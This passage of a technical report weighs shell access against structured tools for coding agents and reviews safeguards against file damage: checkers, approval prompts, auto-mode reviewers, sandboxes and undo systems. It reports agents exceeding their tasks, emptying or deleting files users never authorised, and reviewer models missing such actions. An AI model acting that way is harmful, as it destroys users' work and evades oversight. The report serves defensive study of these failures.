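| Method | Steps by the model | Tool calls | File text sent to the model |
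|---|---|---|---|
| One shell line | 1 | 1 | None |
| `read_file`, one file per step | 301 | 301 | About 45 million tokens |
| `read_file`, 60 files per step | 6 | 301 | 900,000 tokens |
| One program that calls both tools | 1 | 301 | None |
| A `find_duplicates` tool | 1 | 1 | None |

Harnesses can store repeated text and process it at a lower price, so the bill would grow a little more slowly than the token count. But the model would still have to notice that file 12 and file 287 are identical, and it may miss this when reading 300 files. Comparing the files' fingerprints would reveal the match reliably.

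The last two rows show two ways to do this without a shell. A program that calls `read_file` can compare the files without showing them to the model. A purpose-built tool would be just as short, but someone would have had to foresee that Ana would want it.

None of the programs in the shell line changes a file. The line would become dangerous if the agent extended it to delete the copies, for instance by piping their names to `xargs rm`, which splits names at spaces by default and so could delete the wrong files. The agent could instead read the short list and pass each path to a `delete_file` tool. The two or three extra calls would add little overhead, and the agent would keep most of the shell's advantage in this task, which is in the search.

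### Where the loss comes from

An agent without a shell is probably hurt most by losing access to programs and functions that no tool covers. Whether it writes its code in bash seems to matter less. In Xu's study, agents with unrestricted Python did about as well as agents with bash. On TheAgentCompany, agents whose Python programs could use only a fixed set of tools did far worse than agents with bash. The tasks and models were different, so this is not a clean comparison, but it fits ServiceNow's finding that one general tool recovered most of what 83 narrow ones had lost.

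This suggests restricting agents to Python, a less drastic change than removing code execution. Such an agent would avoid several of the slips on Ana's toy disk, such as unset variables and paths split at a space, and would lose little or no ability if Xu's results hold for current models. It could still delete the wrong folder, or start a shell from Python unless a sandbox prevented it. Qwen was also less consistent with Python than with bash.

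A shell lets an agent chain many operations without returning to the model between them. In Mak's study, 94% to 97% of the calls by bash-only agents combined commands. Yet chaining alone added little to the scores. On TheAgentCompany, programs that could chain the structured tools scored only 3.5 points higher than direct calls, while bash scored 24.6 points higher. On APEX-Agents, the programs made no clear difference. They used fewer tokens, but only 65% of their calls succeeded on TheAgentCompany, so a model with more practice might benefit more.

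Patel and colleagues at PwC, a consulting firm that advises clients on AI, tested chaining more directly. They gave 14 models 309 tasks and compared fixed-format calls with Python code that called the same functions. In a separate set of 52 chained tasks, the code was 18.8 points more accurate when a chain had at least 12 calls. But the functions in this test only recorded the calls, and a model that wrote code had to work out the intermediate results itself. The test therefore shows how well models write long series of calls but not how well they handle real results.

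They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls at once. With fixed-format calls, it began to leave some out at 70 to 72 calls, whereas the code it wrote made all 100.

**Tool descriptions.** The model needs a description of every structured tool, and the harness normally sends them all with each request. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used 264,000 tokens per task with bash alone and 569,000 with bash and the 60 tools. The calls and their results were only slightly longer, so the descriptions probably account for most of the difference. Adding the tools raised the cost per task by about half, from $0.37 to $0.55, without clearly lowering the score. Token use was also higher in *SWE-Serve* (2026), where Claude Code and Codex, which have larger tool sets, used more stored text per task than mini-SWE-agent did with the same models.

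Yang and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and Cloudflare of 98% to 99% savings when a model writes code that calls outside tools. Both companies sell services for building agents, and neither tested the method on a coding benchmark. The savings are probably largest for an agent connected to hundreds of tools it rarely uses.

**Training.** Models have seen a great deal of shell code, and Mak and colleagues write that developers train their best models to act through bash. No experiment here isolates the effect of that training, but Patel's results show that it can matter. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points when they had to write code, because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break. Newer OpenAI models did not have this problem. If training can remove such a weakness, it could also make models better with structured tools, and part of the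 present gap would then come from models' greater familiarity with bash.

Even strong models have trouble with quoting in the shell. When ServiceNow let its terminal agents keep notes for later tasks, the agents repeatedly advised writing structured data to a temporary file instead of putting it directly into a command. An agent that sends data in a badly quoted request usually gets an error it can correct, but a badly quoted delete command may remove the wrong files instead.

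### Success and damage in the same run

An agent can do what the user asked and still destroy something along the way, but most of the experiments above check only whether it succeeded. Bechard and colleagues also examined the requests their agents sent, and found that unintended changes were rare whether the agents used a terminal or structured tools. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of damage, but they did not check the state of the system afterwards, and the tasks were simple and ran in separate test systems with no personal files to lose.

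Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure success and damage together. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with shell access on 150 coding tasks. Each task had one automatic test for success and another for a specific kind of harm. The agents solved 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent made the script safe to rerun by emptying one of the two files, which the user had not asked it to change.

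These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues reworded each task until an earlier agent both solved it and caused harm, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 such cases. In the example, the agent's mistake was its choice of action, and a structured `write_file` tool would have emptied the file too.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. Unclear instructions made such damage more likely, but it also occurred in 8.4% of the runs on tasks with clear instructions but some other trap.

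Neither benchmark compares a shell with structured tools on the same tasks. Chen's tests would suit such an experiment because they check the final files, not how the agent produced them. To cover the deletions described in this report, the tasks would also need awkward paths, empty variables and nested quotation marks, as well as valuable files outside the project whose loss the tests could detect.

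## Tests of structured tools and other safeguards

Misread commands seem to cause only a minority of agents' accidents with files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or could have. In 130 of them, the model took a wrong action. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 cases, went beyond its task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27, with some overlap. The 27 include a badly quoted command that wiped a drive and one with an unescaped tilde that deleted someone's home folder. By this count, slips like those on Ana's toy disk make up at most about a fifth of the wrong actions.

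The sample has the usual bias of public reports, and an AI agent did much of the sorting before the researchers reviewed it. Still, it suggests that guarding only against misread commands would leave most of the problem unsolved. Of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, only 39% involved deletion, while 44% involved writing to files and 17% involved leaked secrets.

### A deletion tool, rule by rule

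Suppose Ana's harness has a carefully built version of the `delete_folder` tool, and the model calls it with the path `/home/ana/app/build`. The tool checks the path, counts the files and returns a preview with a one-time code. It deletes the folder only when the model sends the code back in a second call. That call contains no path, so the model cannot mistype it.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
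| `path` is required, absolute and never blank | A missing value that acquires a meaning, as at UniSuper |
| Every character in `path` is literal | Expansion of `~`, `$DIR` or `*` |
| The tool resolves links and `..` before checking the path | A harmless-looking path that leads elsewhere |
| The target must lie inside `/home/ana/app` | Deletion of other folders or of the whole project |
| The target may contain at most 250 files | Deletions much larger than the usual one |
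| The first call returns only a preview | Deletions of a size the model did not expect |
| The tool moves the folder to a trash folder for a week | Immediate, permanent loss |

The model supplies only the path. Ana sets the permitted folder, the file limit and the trash location in a settings file that the agent cannot edit.

Besides resolving links in the path, the tool has to remove any links inside the folder without following them. The 614 junctions that led Claude Code into a live project were links of this kind. Claude Code's own function for removing worktrees, which are extra working copies of a git project, had the same bug. On Windows, it followed links inside a worktree and deleted files outside it, until Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.205. A typed tool can therefore have the same bug as an agent's improvised script, but one correction fixes it for every user.

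The file limit is hard to set. A limit of 250 allows the deletion of the 200 build files and blocks the deletion of the 300 source files, but Ana will have to raise it if her builds grow. If she sets it at 10,000 to avoid having to adjust it, it no longer protects anything in the project.

Moving a folder to the trash takes an instant if both are on the same disk, because the system changes the folder's entry in the directory tree and leaves the data in place. The files keep taking up space until the tool empties the trash. The trash also has to be outside the permitted folder, or the agent could delete it too.

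### The six slips again

Here is what happens if an agent makes the six mistakes from the toy disk with this tool:

| Slip | What the tool receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty variable | A blank, or the literal text `$DIR` | Rejected, not an absolute path |
| Stray space in a path | `/home/ana/ app/build` | Rejected, outside the project |
| Value with a space at its end | The right path followed by a space | Rejected, no such folder |
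| Quoted tilde | `~` | Rejected, not an absolute path |
| Variable expanded by the outer shell | Nothing, because there are no nested shells | Impossible |
| Failed change of directory | `/home/ana/app/biuld` | Rejected, no such folder |

None of the six deletes a file. A stray space in Ana's path deleted 1,775 files on average with the shell. The tool never splits a path in two, so a space anywhere inside the path just gives the name of a folder that does not exist. The tool also has no working directory that a failed `cd` could leave unchanged. It refuses to delete the folder named `~`, which is in Ana's home folder and outside the project, so she has to remove it herself.

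An empty value can still do less serious harm. Suppose a program calls the tool with a path made by joining `/home/ana/app/src/` to a subfolder's name. If the name is blank, the path leads to the source folder, which exists and is inside the project. Only the file limit could stop the deletion, and it would not if `src` held 240 files. The same is true if the model chooses `src` by mistake. In both cases, the model may catch the error in the preview, and Ana can recover the files from the trash.

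These results follow from the rules of an imaginary tool. A real one could have bugs, and agents would also have to use it. Cursor's agent wiped a C drive with `rmdir` even though it had a structured deletion tool, and Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which the rules for an agent's built-in tools did not cover what it did through the shell. Removing the shell would close that gap, but in one set of simulated office tasks it lowered agents' scores by 24 points. The other safeguards all let the agent keep its shell.

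### Checking a command before it runs

A harness can inspect each command string before passing it to the shell. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a checker for Linux shells that works in three stages. It first simplifies the command without running it, for example by unwrapping text inside `bash -c`. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how risky the program and its options are, how sensitive the paths are, whether the command matches one of 139 known dangerous patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. For the path score, CARE expands the tilde, resolves links and distinguishes reading a file from changing it. The total is a weighted sum:

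total = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command if its total score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or above. For totals in between, it blocks the command if one kind of evidence is strong enough by itself and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model. One command in the paper scored 0.60 for its program and zero for everything else, which gave it a total of 0.18, so it went to the language model.

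Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands that they had not used to tune it. They compared it with simpler rules and with language models that judge every command:

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, rules in four layers | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
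| A language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.9%) and blocked three safe ones. Without the path score, the version that uses no language model caught only 52.7%. On 300 harmless tasks, an agent with up to five turns per task solved 65.3% both with CARE and with no checker.

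Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks, however, so the 75.9% catch rate is weak evidence of how well CARE catches accidents. Accidents are also much rarer than dangerous commands were in the test set. According to Liu and colleagues, if 1% of commands were dangerous, then in every 10,000 commands CARE would catch 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 safe ones. But if only one command in 500,000 were a slip, the rate invented earlier for Ana's second year, CARE would block about 6,000 safe commands for each slip it caught. Its false alarms were also more frequent on three other test sets, at 8% to 13%. Such rates are more tolerable for an agent than for a person, because an agent can respond to a false alarm by trying another command.

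### What the text of a command leaves out

Ana's script runs `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`. This deletes 200 files if `DIR` holds the path of the build folder, but 10,000 if `DIR` is empty. Because the command's text is the same in both cases, a checker that reads only the text can't block the accidental deletion without also blocking the routine cleanup.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state the general principle. Let H be everything that happens during an agent's task and π(H) the part of it that a safeguard can observe. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and

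π(H) = π(H′),

then the safeguard cannot reliably tell which of the two it should allow. CARE has the command, the location of the project and some information about the disk, but not the values of the shell's variables.

A checker could read those values from the running shell. It would still have trouble with a `cd` that may fail and with `DIR=$(find_build)`, because the output of `find_build` is unknown until it runs. Checking after expansion is more dependable. If the harness replaced `rm` with a version that inspected its own arguments, that version would receive `/backup`, `/bin` and `/etc` and could refuse to delete them. This would protect only against deletions that use `rm`, though, and `${VAR:?}` already stops the command when the variable is empty, if somebody remembers to write it.

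Claude Code takes a simpler approach in its auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (9 July 2026) reports that, since version 2.1.205, auto mode asks the user before running `rm -rf` on a variable that it cannot resolve from context. The command's text alone does not show what would be deleted, but the user may know the variable's value.

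Whether the rule works depends on what the "context" suggests. If the agent set `DIR` in an earlier command, the variable looks resolved, but Claude Code starts a new shell for each command, so the value is gone. The deletion in Bengaluru happened ten days after Classmethod's report, with a classifier active. If that copy of Claude Code was up to date, the rule did not catch `rm -rf \"$1\"/*`. The context seemed to supply a value for `$1` because `find` was passing a folder to the inner shell. Only the type of quotation marks showed that the outer shell would replace `$1` first. The rule also doesn't catch a stray space, because that command contains no variable.

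Anthropic says it gives the reviewer the current state of the project, which the command text lacks, before a git command that could discard uncommitted work. An earlier version of Claude Code blocked `git reset --hard` and similar commands unless the user had asked to discard local work, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. A harness could also give the reviewer the expanded list of targets before a deletion.

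### Approval by people and by models

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, slightly fewer than the 97% in the company's August figures. Neither rate measures how many dangerous commands get through.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

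Combining the two checks would have helped very little. Testers rejected only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so the combined rate would have been 89.6%. People may be more careful on their own computers than in a test environment where they have nothing to lose. But the commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, and a slip such as a misplaced backslash is much harder to spot.

Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from its own employees' sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

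In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. In these cases the agent chose the wrong action, and nobody has published a comparable miss rate for misquoted commands. One reason to expect a higher rate is that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of earlier commands, partly so that hostile text in the output cannot influence it. If the agent had printed `DIR` and got an empty line, the reviewer would not see that the variable was empty.

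Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, but with a catch rate of 13.6%, most dangerous commands would still be approved even if several times as many were rejected.

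### Sandboxes

A sandbox can limit what a command does without interpreting it. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits when a program tries to change a file, after the shell has finished all its expansions, so the limits apply however the command was quoted.

Suppose Ana confines her agent to `/home/ana/app`. All six slips from the toy disk now have the same result. `rm` fails on the photographs, the settings and the backup, but it deletes all 500 files in the project, including the 300 source files. Ana still loses her work unless she has a copy elsewhere. The project's git history is usually in the same folder, so it would disappear too.

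In Zhong's 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, a sandbox around the project folder could likewise have prevented at most 42%, because the rest did not reach beyond that folder.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fit the work poorly, either blocking tests, builds or access to graphics chips, or failing to protect the files inside them. Many harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn it off permanently. Codex completed all 112 simple file tasks in one test but averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, because it often tried a command in the sandbox first and then repeated it outside. Claude Code, which did not use a sandbox, averaged 1.0.

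### Snapshots, staging and undo

If a harness can reverse a deletion, it does not have to predict which commands are dangerous. It can do this with an overlay, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer. When the agent deletes `build`, the layer records the deletion and hides the folder from the agent, but the 200 files are still on the disk. Ana can then commit the layer, which applies the changes to the disk, or discard it.

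However, other programs cannot read the agent's changes until Ana commits them, and she cannot undo them afterward. Gyawali and colleagues therefore propose an inverse overlay for NaSh, their natural-language shell. It changes the real disk immediately and saves the old versions of the files in the layer. Ana could keep working for days and then restore the deleted photographs while keeping the agent's other changes. The old versions use up disk space, so NaSh would eventually have to discard the oldest. NaSh is a design without measurements, but researchers have since built and tested related systems.

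Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes for review, takes a snapshot after every command, and shows the agent which files changed. They tested it on 11 ordinary-looking commands with hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deletes documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the earlier state in eight. In the other three, it assumed the changes were a normal part of the task, including one where a script had copied the source code to a new place and deleted the original.

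YoloFS still held those three sets of changes for the user to reject, but the test had no real users, so it does not show whether they would have rejected them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. None of the tasks involved a quoting mistake, but if one made a routine cleanup delete 10,000 files, the list of deletions should be easier to notice than one missing document. On the 112 simple tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 without lowering Claude Code's success rate.

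Several other groups have measured how long it takes to save and restore an agent's files. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that each step of a coding agent changed only about 0.005% of the file data, so their system stores only the changes. It also saves running programs. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, in which an agent works on a separate branch of the disk. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes an earlier, much slower snapshot system.

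| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Copying the whole folder | 0.1 to 10 seconds per copy |
| Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing | About 1.8 seconds per operation, 14.5% overhead |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| BranchFS | Under 0.35 ms to create a branch, under 1 ms for a small commit |
| YoloFS | Reading and writing at most 2% slower than an ordinary Linux disk |

The times come from different machines and tasks, and a system that takes snapshots quickly can still be slow at other operations. When Zhong and colleagues tested BranchFS, operations such as renaming and deleting files took more than 20 times as long as on the other systems. DeltaBox saves while the language model is generating its next answer, so the agent does not have to wait. Speed no longer seems to be a good reason to leave out undo, at least on Linux, but the feature is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents*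 (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### What undo cannot restore

According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), something can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of its earlier state, the person or agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A deleted build folder on Ana's laptop can meet all three conditions, but a sent email cannot meet the third.

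Files on a shared drive are difficult to restore. A snapshot of Ana's laptop doesn't contain the files on her company's server, so the server needs its own snapshots. Even then, a colleague may have changed a file since the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with small text files. Restoring the old version brought back the original text but erased the later edits. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the program left the conflict for a person to resolve.

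Network requests can do lasting damage within seconds. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a database at the hosting provider, and a snapshot of the agent's own computer would not have restored it. NaSh would block network access unless the user allows it for a given command. This is safe, but agents often need the network to install packages or read documentation.

Two newer systems delay risky actions instead. Cordon changes files in a temporary copy and queues outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. It rolled back local changes in a median of 4.17 ms. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. If an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until every step has succeeded. In a test, it stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and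 sent all 500 that should have.

When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail at random, Atomix finished 17 of 30 shopping-service tasks cleanly. Simply restoring the last saved state did almost as well, with 16. So Atomix's extra machinery helps mainly with actions that can't be undone.

Both systems depend on correct labels. If someone labels the deletion of a database as reversible, Atomix will carry it out at once. Such labels are hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools for agents on a five-level scale of reversibility. When one of them later reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals. Of the 73 new ratings that differed, 67 were more cautious.

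### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Misread commands | Wrong choices | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed deletion tool instead of a shell | Prevents nearly all | Limits them to the project and keeps deleted files for a week | Up to 24 points of task success | The tool's rules and experiments on capability |
| CARE | Catches those that are visible in the text | Catches some | 2.32 ms per command, no clear loss of success | 549 commands, the dangerous ones mostly attacks |
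| Approval by the user | Probably catches few | Catches few | Frequent interruptions | 1,053 testers, who caught 13.6% |
| Auto mode | Catches some that are visible in the text | Catches most | 0.4% of ordinary actions wrongly blocked | The same 1,053 commands and 52 real actions |
| Sandbox around the project | Limits the damage to the project | Limits the damage to the project | Some blocked work and repeated commands | The operating system's rules and 290 reports |
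| Snapshots or staging | Reverses them if someone notices in time | Reverses them if someone notices in time | Usually milliseconds | Speed tests and 11 tasks with hidden damage |
| Delayed external actions | Holds back messages and requests | Holds back messages and requests | Later delivery, and someone must label each action | 1,000 test emails |

The first four safeguards must detect a bad deletion before it happens, from its path, text or context. A sandbox and a snapshot work equally well whether the cause was a misplaced quotation mark or a bad decision, which matters because most of the wrong actions in Zhong's reports were bad decisions. They also compensate for each other's weaknesses. On Ana's disk, the sandbox would save the photographs and the backup, and a snapshot stored outside the agent's reach would restore the 500 project files.

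No published experiment has tested all of these safeguards on the same set of accidental errors. Most tests used attacks, obviously dangerous commands or scripts with planted damage. Nearly all systems for undoing changes run on Linux, but the `rmdir` commands that emptied whole drives ran on Windows, where Cursor's agents had no sandbox for terminal commands.
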